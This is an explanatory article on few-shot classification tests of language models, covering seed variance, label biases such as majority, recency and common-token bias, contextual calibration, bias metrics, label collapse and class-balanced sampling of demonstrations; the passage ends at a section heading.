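# Contextual Calibration and Seed Variance in Few-Shot Evaluations of Language Models

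## What a few-shot classification test measures

A large language model is a computer program that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Evaluators can use such a model as a classifier without further training. They write a prompt that contains a few examples of the task with the right answers, add a new case at the end, and check which answer the model makes most probable. A few-shot classification test repeats this for hundreds or thousands of cases whose answers the evaluator already knows, and the score summarises how often the model gets them right.

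*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gave the name *in-context learning* to performing a task from the text of the prompt alone. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. Each labelled example in the prompt is a *demonstration*, and a *k-shot* prompt contains k of them, so a zero-shot prompt has none. Fine-tuning, the older alternative, changes the weights and typically needs thousands of labelled examples, so in-context learning remains in use where labelled data are scarce.

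Few-shot prompting is also quick, since changing the prompt immediately produces a new classifier. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) count this as an advantage in *Calibrate Before Use*. It is a drawback too for an evaluator, because two people who test the same model with different prompts are in effect testing two classifiers.

### The prompt and its parts

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with a two-shot prompt for judging the sentiment of film reviews:

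```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The first two lines are demonstrations, and the last contains the test input. The model has to continue the text after the final "Sentiment:".

Zhao and colleagues divide a prompt into a format, a set of demonstrations and the order of those demonstrations. The *format* is the template around the demonstrations, here the words "Input:" and "Sentiment:" and their layout. An evaluator could also phrase the task as a question. For SST-2, a standard dataset of sentences from film reviews, Zhao and colleagues used 15 formats, including some in question-and-answer style and some made to look like web pages. The format also includes the *label words*, which stand for the classes. Here they are "Positive" and "Negative", but they could also be "good" and "bad".

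The *demonstrations* are the particular labelled reviews, which the evaluator usually draws at random from a larger pool. Their *order* is a separate choice, and it matters because the model processes text from left to right. Two demonstrations have two possible orders, four have 24, and eight have 40,320, so evaluators don't test them all.

Cho and Inoue (2025), in *StaICC*, a toolkit for standardising such tests, put the whole procedure in one expression:

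o(x) = C[ select( Θ( T(D, x) ) ) ]

T is the template, D is the ordered list of demonstrations, x is the test input, and Θ is the model. "Select" keeps only the probabilities of the label words, and C is any correction the evaluator then applies to them. Changing any of these can change the answer for x.

### From probabilities to a predicted label

Take the prompt above, with "Amazing." as the test input. GPT-3 spreads its probability over about 50,000 possible next tokens, and most of them are not labels at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Positive" gets 0.12 and "Negative" gets 0.03, while the remaining 0.85 goes to everything else. The evaluator keeps the two label probabilities and divides each by their sum:

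- Positive: 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.03) = 0.80
- Negative: 0.03 / (0.12 + 0.03) = 0.20

The prediction is the label with the highest result, here Positive. Dividing by the sum never changes which label is highest, but it makes the numbers comparable across test inputs and gives each prediction a *confidence*, here 80%. It also discards the total probability the model gave to the labels. Raw probabilities of 0.0012 and 0.0003 would give the same 80%, although the model would then be giving very little probability to either label coming next.

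When a label is longer than one token, the next token alone may not identify it. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of a banking task with the labels "card_arrived" and "card_declined", which start the same way. The paper arranges the labels as a tree of tokens and runs the model again while moving down the branches. Brown and colleagues instead compared whole answers, mostly by probability per token so that long answers were not penalized for their length. On three datasets they got better results by dividing an answer's probability by its probability after a bare cue such as "Answer:". They also preferred meaningful label words, such as "True" and "False" rather than 0 and 1.

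An evaluator can also let the model write its answer and check the text, without using label probabilities. The *Task Configuration Reference* for lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source testing program from the research group EleutherAI, lists both kinds of test. Written answers suit many tasks, but corrections like C need the label probabilities, which the written answer alone does not supply.

### Accuracy and macro-F1

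*Accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly. It is easy to read, but it depends heavily on how common each class is in the test set, as Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection*, stresses. *Macro-F1* gives every class the same say. For each class, the evaluator computes

F1 = 2 × correct / (predicted + actual)

where "correct" counts the inputs of that class that the model got right, "predicted" counts how often the model gave that label, and "actual" counts how many inputs really belong to the class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these F1 scores.

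Suppose a model classifies 100 reviews, 90 positive and 10 negative. With prompt A, it answers "Positive" every time. With prompt B, it correctly labels 75 of the positive reviews and 8 of the negative ones.

| | Positive reviews right | Negative reviews right | Accuracy | F1, Positive | F1, Negative | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
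| Prompt B | 75 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 83% | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Prompt A has the higher accuracy but is useless for finding bad reviews. This is an extreme case of *label bias*, a tendency to favour some labels whatever the input. On a lopsided test set, accuracy can fail to show this bias at all. On a balanced test set of 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, the same behaviour would give 50% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.33, so both measures would show it.

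Macro-F1 still depends on the mix of classes. If the test set had 90 negative reviews instead of 10, and prompt B handled each class as well as before, its macro-F1 would rise from 0.69 to 0.82. A second formula, also called macro-F1, averages precision (how often a given label is right) over the classes, averages recall (how much of each class the model finds) over the classes, and then combines the two averages. For prompt B it gives 0.73. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, showed that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently, so a paper that reports macro-F1 should give the formula. Papers also differ in whether they report macro-F1 at all. Of the 29 papers on in-context learning that Cho and Inoue reviewed, some reported accuracy, some macro-F1 and some both.

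### Seeds, means and standard deviations

Computers make "random" choices by a fixed arithmetic procedure that starts from a number called the *seed*, so the same seed gives the same choices. In a few-shot test, the seed mainly determines which demonstrations are drawn from the pool and in what order they appear. If the evaluator tests on a random subset of the cases, a seed determines that subset too. Reading off label probabilities adds no further randomness. Zhao and colleagues kept the format fixed and varied the demonstrations, and their zero-shot scores have a standard deviation of 0.0 because a prompt without demonstrations left nothing to vary.

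A new seed can change different things even within one paper. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, a 2025 paper on condensing many demonstrations into a short summary, averages every result over three seeds. According to its evaluation notes, ordinary few-shot prompts take the first n examples from a list shuffled using the seed, so a new seed changes both the choice of demonstrations and their order. When the prompt has room for the entire pool, only the order changes. The spread over three seeds therefore reflects the choice and order of demonstrations in some rows of results, but only their order in others.

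Evaluators also differ in how often they draw demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues used one set of demonstrations for the whole test, then repeated the test with other sets. Brown and colleagues drew fresh demonstrations for every test input. If one set serves the whole test, an unlucky draw biases every prediction in the same direction. With fresh draws, the effects of good and bad sets partly cancel within a single run, and scores should vary less from seed to seed. The score is then an average over many prompts, which is a fair thing to measure but gives little information about how any one prompt would perform.

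According to lm-evaluation-harness' *CLI Reference*, the program takes four seeds, one of which controls the few-shot examples and defaults to 1234. Running a test twice with the defaults therefore uses the same demonstrations both times and doesn't measure the spread between draws. The program stores the few-shot seed with the results, as the code in lm-evaluation-harness' *Entry Points* shows, so another evaluator can repeat the draw. Cho and Inoue's toolkit goes further and assigns each test input a fixed sequence of demonstrations. Repeated runs then don't vary because everyone uses the same draw, but the model depends on its demonstrations as much as before.

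When evaluators run several seeds, they usually report a mean and a standard deviation. Suppose five seeds give accuracies of 62, 71, 78, 80 and 84%. The *mean* is their sum, 375, divided by 5, or 75%. To find the *sample standard deviation*, the evaluator subtracts the mean from each score (−13, −4, 3, 5 and 9), squares the differences (169, 16, 9, 25 and 81) and adds the squares to get 300. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of runs, gives 75, and the square root of 75 is about 8.7. The evaluator would report 75.0 ± 8.7%.

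The divisor is 4 rather than 5 because the mean is calculated from the same five scores, which makes the distances from it slightly too small on average. *Stability of In-Context Learning* (2025) also uses five seeds, and its formula divides by 4. Dividing by 5 would give 7.7. Some software does this by default, so a careful paper states which divisor it used.

The 8.7 describes how far single runs tend to fall from their mean. The uncertainty of the mean itself is smaller. The 8.7 covers only what the seeds varied, so if all five runs shared one format, it does not show how another format would have performed.

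### Why one score is not enough

A few-shot score depends on the prompt as well as the model and dataset. Zhao and colleagues gave a GPT-3 model of 2.7 billion parameters four demonstrations from SST-2, and changing only their order moved accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that reordering demonstrations still changes scores almost as much as replacing them, in newer models of up to 27 billion parameters and in GPT-5-nano. Cho and Inoue collected published accuracies for GPT2-XL on AGNews, a dataset of news stories in four topics, and found that they ranged from 31.7% to 65.6% across five papers. They regard differences in prompt templates as a main reason, and observe that researchers usually keep track of the model and the correction method but often overlook the template and the demonstrations. If a new method beats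 an old one by five points but the two were tested with different prompts, the prompts alone could account for the difference.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

One response to this problem is to estimate how much a prompt biases the model towards each label and then correct for that bias. Zhao and colleagues call their version *contextual calibration*, and it works like zeroing a scale before weighing. They measure the probability the model assigns to each label when the test input has no content, for instance "N/A", and use the results to adjust the label probabilities for real inputs.

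In most of machine learning, a model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example that of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. The evaluator groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. If a model is 90% confident on a group of 100 inputs and gets 70 right, the gap is 20 points. Zhao and colleagues state in a footnote that their goal is distinct from this *confidence calibration*.

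A model can have perfect confidence calibration and still be useless as a classifier. If it gives "Positive" and "Negative" 50% each for every review in a balanced test set, its confidence matches its accuracy, but it does no better than chance. Calibration can also improve while accuracy stays the same. The method of Dhar and colleagues cut the expected calibration error of Google's Gemini-2.5-flash from 12.2% to 4.5% on prompts with randomly drawn demonstrations, without changing any predicted label. It sharpens or flattens all the label probabilities together, so the most probable label stays the same. Contextual calibration adjusts each label by a different amount, so it can change the most probable label and therefore the accuracy. Dhar and colleagues say such bias corrections "target accuracy rather than calibration", which is correct if calibration means the match between confidence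 and accuracy, as they use the word.

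## Checking whether the prompt biases the predictions

An evaluator has to check for label bias before correcting it, and accuracy alone often doesn't reveal it. The bias can come from the choice or order of demonstrations, the label words, or the vocabulary of the test inputs. Researchers have measured each source, and knowing the sources makes the results of the checks easier to interpret.

### Majority label bias and recency bias

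In 2021, Zhao and colleagues traced much of GPT-3's instability to three biases. They studied two of these biases with the 2.7-billion-parameter model and four-shot prompts for SST-2. Each of the four demonstrations can be Positive (P) or Negative (N), which gives sixteen possible label sequences, from P P P P to N N N N. They counted how often the model answered "Positive" under each sequence, on a validation set with equal numbers of both classes. An accurate model would answer "Positive" about half the time under every sequence.

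GPT-3 heavily favoured whichever class had more demonstrations in the prompt, a tendency called *majority label bias*. This bias also explains why one demonstration could be worse than none. On DBPedia, a dataset with 14 equally common topics, mean accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated the class of that demonstration. GPT-3 also repeated answers from the prompt when completing facts such as "Obama was born in". When the prompt contained four completed facts, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four earlier answers, though only 24.7% of the correct answers did.

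*Recency bias* is the tendency to repeat labels from near the end of the prompt. With the balanced sequence P P N N, the model strongly preferred Negative. With P P P N, nearly 90% of its predictions were Negative, even though three of the four demonstrations were Positive. In the fact-completion task, the model overpredicted the answers from the first and second demonstrations by about 8 percentage points each, the third by 14 and the fourth by 16.

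Majority label bias is still easy to provoke in newer open models. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations all labelled "cat" and then asked them to classify descriptions of dogs. Accuracy was 12% or lower in every model, compared with 51–86% with balanced demonstrations. Qwen3-8B got 42% of the dogs right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none when all eight were. These figures count only dogs, so the drop looks larger than it would on a balanced test, where a model that always answers "cat" scores 50%. Liu also replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words. The models then put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". If models draw their answers mainly from the labels they have just seen, they may find it very hard to predict a class with no demonstration in the prompt.

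### Why late demonstrations do not always win

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, looked for the source of recency bias inside three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They focused on attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Their prompts paired short sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", so the models could not have learned the right answers in training.

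In Qwen3-4B, about ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, find demonstrations of the same class as the test input and copy their labels. The readers attend more to late demonstrations. The match score that sets their attention rises by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label to the last (a nat is a unit of log-probability equal to a factor of about 2.7), so, other things being equal, the last label gets 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first.

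About two dozen other heads, the "brakes", push against the most recent label. Gao and Gao disabled 24 of them by replacing each head's output with its average. The model's margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, nearly tripled, rising by 1.39 nats, while disabling 24 random heads added only 0.22. The brakes make the model less confident in general, but without them it preferred whichever label came last.

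The cancellation works only on average. Reordering twelve demonstrations left the mean margin unchanged but moved the margin by more than one nat on half of the prompts. An evaluator who uses a single order for the whole test can therefore still see a strong order effect in a model that is neutral on average. Gao and Gao studied only two-class tasks with up to twelve demonstrations, and they don't know how training produces the brakes. They expected fine-tuning on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen the brakes, but their strength stayed about the same.

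### Preferences for particular words and topics

*Common token bias*, the third bias in Zhao and colleagues, is a preference for words that were frequent in the model's training text. It can occur without demonstrations in the prompt. On DBPedia, GPT-3 predicted the class "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two are equally common in the data. Across the 14 topics, the correlation between a label word's frequency in Google's word counts and how often the model predicted it was 0.67. Word frequency therefore accounts for about 45% of the variation in prediction rates (0.67 squared), though this is a rough estimate because there are only 14 labels.

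The test inputs can also bias the model towards a label. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) calls this *domain-label bias*. Its example is a model that decides from medical notes whether a patient is sick or healthy. Medical vocabulary appears mostly in texts about illness, so the words alone may push the model towards "sick".

To measure the effect, Fei and colleagues gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, strings of random words in place of real inputs. The task was to label tweets as "hate" or "neutral". Random English words produced no preference for either label. With random words taken from the tweets themselves, GPT-J gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05, although the strings made no sense. Their measure of domain-label bias is the distance between the two results:

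bias = ½ × Σ | P(label, random English words) − P(label, random words from the dataset) |

The sum runs over the labels. If the English words gave exactly 50% each, the bias here would be ½ × (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45.

On the datasets where this bias was large, GPT-J rarely did better than random guessing. More demonstrations did not help. On three tweet datasets with a large bias, its average macro-F1 was 56.0 with no demonstrations, 50.8 with eight and 53.7 with sixteen. GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters did not reliably improve with size on such tasks either. An evaluator could easily conclude from poor scores on these datasets that the model can't do the task, when part of the problem is a fixed bias toward one label.

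### Counting the answers

The check that needs the least compute uses predictions the evaluator already has, comparing how often the model gave each label with how often that label is the correct answer. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a benchmark of Bengali social media posts, divides the first number by the second and calls the result the bias ratio. The language models it tested overused vague catch-all categories and underused informative ones. In a sample of 500 posts, human annotators put 20 in the category "Technology", while the models put 8.25 there on average, a ratio of 0.41. For "Other" the ratio was 1.22. The labels for sarcastic and hateful posts had the lowest ratios, 0.25 and 0.20.

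Small differences can be due to chance. If a model had no preference and labelled 200 balanced inputs, its share of "Positive" answers would still vary from test to test, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 200). A gap of 15 points or more on a test of that size is worth investigating.

The main score may not reveal such a gap. *Not in My Backyard* (2025) tested six language models on finding attitudes towards homeless people in text. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a few-shot macro-F1 of about 44, which the study describes as moderate and at face value good enough for monitoring. But every model predicted opposition to local housing or services (the "not in my backyard" attitude) too often and factual claims too rarely. According to the study, gaps of 10 to 60 percentage points change which attitudes appear common.

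Label rates can also look fine when the predictions are bad. If a model mislabels 30 of 100 positive reviews and 30 of 100 negative ones, it predicts each label exactly 100 times. So the evaluator should also compute accuracy for each class. For example, *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o, given a few-shot prompt, had to tell "sensing" learners from "intuitive" ones by their conversations with an AI. It got 112 of the 114 sensing learners right and none of the 39 intuitive ones. Its overall accuracy was 73%, slightly below the 75% it would have had by answering "sensing" every time.

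The demonstrations in that study did not reliably reduce the bias, and sometimes they reversed it. When GPT-4o classified learners as "active" or "reflective", few-shot prompting switched its bias to "active", and it recognised 69% of the active learners but 41% of the reflective ones. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the count for every prompt, since the result for a zero-shot prompt is a poor guide to the result for a few-shot one.

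Unequal class accuracy may come from label bias, or from one class being harder than another. Sarcasm, for example, is hard for people to spot too. Inputs without any content help separate the two explanations.

### Asking about nothing

A content-free input such as "N/A" gives the model no reason to choose either label, so any preference it shows is bias. Zhao and colleagues put "N/A" in place of the test review in the two-shot sentiment prompt shown earlier, which has one Negative and one Positive demonstration. GPT-3 gave Positive a probability of 61.8%, where an unbiased model would give 50%. The check takes one extra model run per prompt and no labelled data. It has to be repeated whenever the demonstrations, their order or the format changes, because each of these can affect the result.

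"N/A" may not be a neutral input. When Fei and colleagues used it as the reference for correcting GPT-J on sentiment tasks, the corrected predictions leaned towards Positive. This would happen if the model treated "N/A" as slightly negative, because the correction would then take too much away from the Negative label. Replacing it with a single random English word gave better results overall. No generic placeholder can reveal domain-label bias, which only appears when the input contains words from the dataset. It is therefore sensible to compare the results from a placeholder, some random English words and some random words from the test inputs. Strong disagreement among the three helps show where the bias comes from.

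### BiasScore and relative standard deviation

With many tasks or models to compare, an evaluator needs the bias as a number. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, propose two. *BiasScore* measures bias in the label probabilities:

BiasScore = ½ × Σ | p̄(y) − 1/n |

Here n is the number of classes and p̄(y) is the average probability the model gives to label y on real inputs. To compute p̄(y), the evaluator averages over the inputs of each true class, then averages the class results, so that an uneven mix of classes doesn't count as bias. Reif and Schwartz set aside 32 labelled inputs per task for this. A BiasScore of 0 means the average probabilities are equal.

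*Relative standard deviation* (RSD) measures bias in the outcomes. It compares the accuracy on each class, accᵢ, with the accuracy on the whole test, acc:

RSD = √( (1/n) × Σ (accᵢ − acc)² ) / acc

Take three invented models on a balanced test of positive and negative reviews:

| | Average P(Positive), positive reviews | Average P(Positive), negative reviews | BiasScore | Accuracy, positive | Accuracy, negative | RSD |
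|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 95% | 45% | 0.36 |
| Model B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Model C | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |

For model A, the average probability of Positive over the two classes is (0.70 + 0.52) / 2 = 0.61, and the average for Negative is 0.39. Each is 0.11 away from 0.50, so BiasScore is ½ × (0.11 + 0.11) = 0.11. Model A's accuracy on the whole test is 70%, and its accuracy on each class differs from that by 25 points, so RSD is 0.25 / 0.70 = 0.36.

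Model B assigns Positive a probability of 55% on every input, so its BiasScore is tiny, but it misclassifies every negative review. Model C makes no mistakes despite having the worst BiasScore of the three. Reif and Schwartz therefore suggest reporting accuracy alongside BiasScore. They add that a bias like model C's could still cause errors on harder inputs.

RSD is hard to compare across tasks with different numbers of classes. On a balanced test with n classes, a model that always gives the same label has an RSD of √(n − 1), which is 1 for two classes and about 1.73 for four. An RSD of 0.9 is therefore close to the worst case for two classes but much less extreme for ten.

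Reif and Schwartz measured RSD and BiasScore on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using ten Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. With two demonstrations or none, RSD was at least 0.6, and around 0.9 for models without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). It fell to about 0.4 with eight demonstrations and barely improved with sixteen. BiasScore ranged from 0.25 without demonstrations to about 0.05 in the best case.

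The two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. Instruction tuning and larger size lowered RSD, but often came with a higher BiasScore. The models' accuracy was more even across classes, while their average probability was often spread less evenly across labels. An evaluator who reported only one measure could therefore make the same model look more or less biased, depending on which measure they chose.

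### Separation and label collapse

The last check looks at how the model treats individual inputs. For a two-class task, *separation* is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two label words:

sep(x) = log( P(first label word | x) / P(second label word | x) )

In the earlier example, "Positive" had a probability of 0.12 and "Negative" 0.03, so the separation is log(0.12/0.03) = log(4), or about 1.39. A separation of zero means the two labels are equally probable. A positive separation means the first label is more probable, and a negative one means the second is.

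It helps to look at how the values are spread over many inputs. If the classifier works well, the positive reviews mostly lie above zero and the negative ones below. Sometimes the two groups are well separated but both are shifted to one side. Zhao and colleagues show such a case, a sentiment prompt with 67% accuracy because GPT-3 called too many reviews Positive. The best threshold for "Positive" was a probability of 0.68 rather than 0.50, or about 0.75 rather than zero on the separation scale, and it would have raised accuracy to 94%. The model could tell the reviews apart, but the prompt had shifted their values upward. In the worst case, the two groups lie on top of each other on one side of zero, and no threshold can separate them.

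Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, studied prompts on which a model gives the same label whatever the input, which they call *label collapse*. They tested five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base write text left to right, as GPT-3 does. LLaDA-Base, LLaDA-Instruct and iLLaDA are diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps. Guo and Yuan tried 20 pairs of label words, four ways of arranging the demonstrations and up to 30 demonstrations, with 200 test queries in each condition. For ten of the pairs, they used the same film reviews and changed only the label words, so that "wet" might stand for a good review and "dry" for a bad one.

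Half of the queries belonged to each class, so a model that collapses to one answer scores about 50%, the same as random guessing. With eight demonstrations in alternating order and the ordinary labels "positive" and "negative", four of the five models answered "positive" to 88–91% of the queries. On the alternating prompts where these models leaned to "positive", accuracy was mostly close to 50%, and only iLLaDA did well, with 87–96%. With "circle" and "square" as labels, all five models answered "circle" every time, but "strong" and "weak" worked for all of them. With the same arrangement of demonstrations, Llama-3 collapsed on 13 of the 18 label pairs for which its answers were readable, and Qwen3.5 collapsed on 7 of 20.

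Sentiment is an easy task, so these failure rates are surprisingly high. Each label pair had one template and one fixed pool of demonstrations, and other prompts might do better. An earlier version of the template, with a space after the final "Answer:", produced a bias in a different direction. The rates are therefore better evidence of how easily a prompt can go wrong than of how often these models fail in general use.

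The prompts with eight demonstrations had four of each class, so majority label bias cannot explain the results. Guo and Yuan found a better explanation in the models' existing preferences for certain label words. They ran each query with no demonstrations and recorded which label word had the higher probability. In 33 of the 45 combinations of model and label pair that collapsed, the model later collapsed towards that same word. When they also removed the query, leaving only the answer slot, the words matched in 28 of 37 cases. An evaluator can therefore screen candidate label words with little compute before writing any demonstrations.

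The screening can pick the wrong label. Llama-3 preferred "wet" to "dry" without demonstrations but collapsed towards "dry" with them. In a follow-up with four news topics and seven models, the preferred word was the one the model collapsed towards in only 33% of the collapsed conditions, compared with 25% by chance, so the method is much weaker with more labels.

These results also complicate the common token bias explanation, which implies that the models should usually collapse to the more frequent word of a pair. They did so in only 7 of the 14 collapsed cases in which one word was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other, which is no better than chance. The models do prefer some label words to others, but word counts don't predict those preferences well here, so an evaluator is better off measuring them directly.

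Recency bias did not behave as expected either. In the alternating arrangement, a prompt with an odd number of demonstrations has one extra positive example and ends on the positive label, so majority label bias and recency bias should both push the model towards that label. For several combinations of model and label pair, the predictions moved away from it. Guo and Yuan offer no explanation, though the brake heads that Gao and Gao describe would have this effect.

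Guo and Yuan suggest treating a separation beyond 3 in either direction as a warning sign. At 3, one label word is about 20 times as probable as the other. Across 1,502 conditions, 92.5% of those the rule flagged had collapsed, and the rule caught 84.7% of all collapses. Moving the threshold between 2 and 5 and loosening or tightening the definition of collapse changed the first figure to between 77% and 99% and the second to between 52% and 95%, so 3 is only a reasonable default.

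In 88% of conditions, the share of "positive" predictions differed by less than 10 points between the model's written answers and its label probabilities. The clearest exception was LLaDA-Instruct with the labels "true" and "false". It wrote "true" for most queries, although its label probabilities still distinguished the two classes. An evaluator who scores written answers should check them for bias as well as the label probabilities.

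Some apparent collapses come from faults in the scoring program. In one condition, LLaDA-Base answered "ancient" to all 200 queries, but the program read only the first token, "an", and recorded none of the answers as valid. Printing a few raw answers before computing any statistics would have caught this.

Repeating a test over several seeds may not expose a collapse. Guo and Yuan drew ten new random orders for each of six conditions, some fully collapsed and some only leaning toward one side. The direction of the bias stayed the same in all 60 draws. A collapsed prompt can thus score 50% with a small standard deviation, which a reader might take as a sign of reliability.

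### How far the bias persists in larger models

Most of the direct measurements above come from open models with fewer than 50 billion parameters. The GPT-4o and Gemini results show that larger commercial models can be biased too, but each covers only one task. The broadest recent evidence on large models concerns a related effect, *answer-position bias*, which is a model's tendency to favour a multiple-choice option because of its place in the list.

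In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4. They used MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam-style questions with four options each, and ran the test four times, with the right answer always at (A), then always at (B), and so on. The table gives the difference in percentage points between each model's accuracy at its best and worst positions. "Reasoning" means that the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, prompted by the phrase "Let's think step by step" or by five worked examples.

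| Model | Zero-shot, direct answer | Five-shot, direct answer | Zero-shot, reasoning | Five-shot, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
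| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. For direct answers, that conclusion depends heavily on the smallest model's poor result. DeepSeek-V4 had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B in both direct-answer columns. Written reasoning had a clearer effect, cutting the gap to 5.5 points or less for every Qwen3 model and for DeepSeek-V4. The other two models did not benefit consistently. DeepSeek-V3.2's gap fell from 10.1 to 1.0 points with five demonstrations but rose from 1.6 to 3.4 with none. With no demonstrations, GPT-5.2's gap did not change, and with five it grew from 2.2 to 8.1 points.

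Demonstrations made the gap much larger in three models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.2, when the models answered directly. Li and colleagues point out that the correct answers in the demonstrations may not have been spread evenly over the four letters. That would be majority label bias, with the option letters as labels.

The gaps were often larger in languages other than English. With written reasoning and no demonstrations, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. These tests used only 1,425 questions per position, so a difference of a point or two may be noise, but a difference of 20 points is not. DeepSeek-V4 stayed at 3.4 or below in all five languages. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a smaller gap when Li and colleagues switched on its thinking mode, which makes it write a long chain of reasoning before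 answering.

Results on answer-position bias don't carry over directly to label bias. In multiple choice, the options are part of each test question, and an evaluator can shuffle them so that no position is right more often than another. In classification, the label words mean the same thing for every input, so a preference for "Positive" makes errors more likely on every negative review. The experiment also kept the letters in alphabetical order, so a preference for the letter "A" would produce the same gap as a preference for the first option. For label bias, the study therefore suggests only that large models can still be swayed by prompt features unrelated to the right answer, and that the size of the effect varies so much between models, languages and prompts that an evaluator has to measure it for the test at hand.

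## Choosing and ordering balanced examples

A model may favour one label because the prompt contains more demonstrations of that class. An evaluator can rule out this cause when choosing the demonstrations, before correcting any probabilities. *Class-balanced sampling* draws demonstrations at random but gives every class the same number, as far as the number of shots allows.

### The sampling procedure

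For a k-shot prompt and a task with L classes, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Set the test items aside. The remaining labelled examples are the pool.
2. Split the pool into one group per label.
3. Draw ⌊k/L⌋ examples at random from each group, without drawing any example twice. The brackets mean "round down".
4. If k is not a multiple of L, some places are still empty. Pick that many different labels at random and draw one more example for each.
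5. Shuffle all k examples and write them into the prompt in that order.

The seed fixes the random choices in steps 3 to 5.

With eight shots and two classes, step 3 draws four examples per class and step 4 is not needed. The shuffle then produces one of 70 possible label sequences (8! / (4! × 4!)). TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by the type of answer they ask for, has six classes. With eight shots, step 3 draws one example per class and leaves two places, which go to two different classes. There are 15 possible pairs, and each class has a one-in-three chance of getting a second example. Each prompt is slightly uneven, but the extra examples even out across classes over many seeds. Filling both places from the whole leftover pool would be simpler, but it would favour common classes. Even if all classes were equally common, both places would go to the same class about one time in six.

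Step 1 matters because a model can copy the answer to a test item that also appears among the demonstrations. Evaluators also need to keep the examples they used while writing the prompt out of the test set. Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026), in *TraceLLM*, tested whether models can link software requirements to their design documents and test cases. They split the labelled pairs 4:2:4, took demonstrations from the first part, compared prompts on the second and scored the best prompts on the third. They point out that an earlier study of this task reported results on the same data used to design its prompt.

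Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, used much the same procedure for models that answer questions about images. They drew ten sets of demonstrations for each task and number of shots, used the same ten sets for every test image, and reported the mean and standard deviation. Where possible, they also balanced a second feature by mixing ordinary images with edited ones, such as a peacock with three legs. An evaluator can do the same with any feature that might bias the answers, though each added feature creates more groups to cover with the same few demonstrations.

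If there are more classes than shots, step 3 draws nothing and step 4 picks k classes, so the other classes have no demonstration. For example, an eight-shot prompt for DBPedia's 14 topics omits six of them. A model that only predicted labels from its prompt could then get at most 8/14, or 57%, on a balanced test. Real models can predict labels missing from the prompt. With one demonstration, GPT-3 scored well above the 7% it would get by always repeating that label. But in Liu's "cat" and "dog" experiments, some models rarely predicted a class that the prompt left out.

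The most direct remedy for missing classes is to use more shots. Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues, in *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, fix the number of examples per class instead of the total, so the prompt grows with the number of classes. If the prompt would be too long, the evaluator can list all the classes in an instruction and vary the omitted classes across seeds. The mean score then no longer depends on one arbitrary choice of omitted classes, although each run's score still does.

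### How often random sampling gives a lopsided prompt

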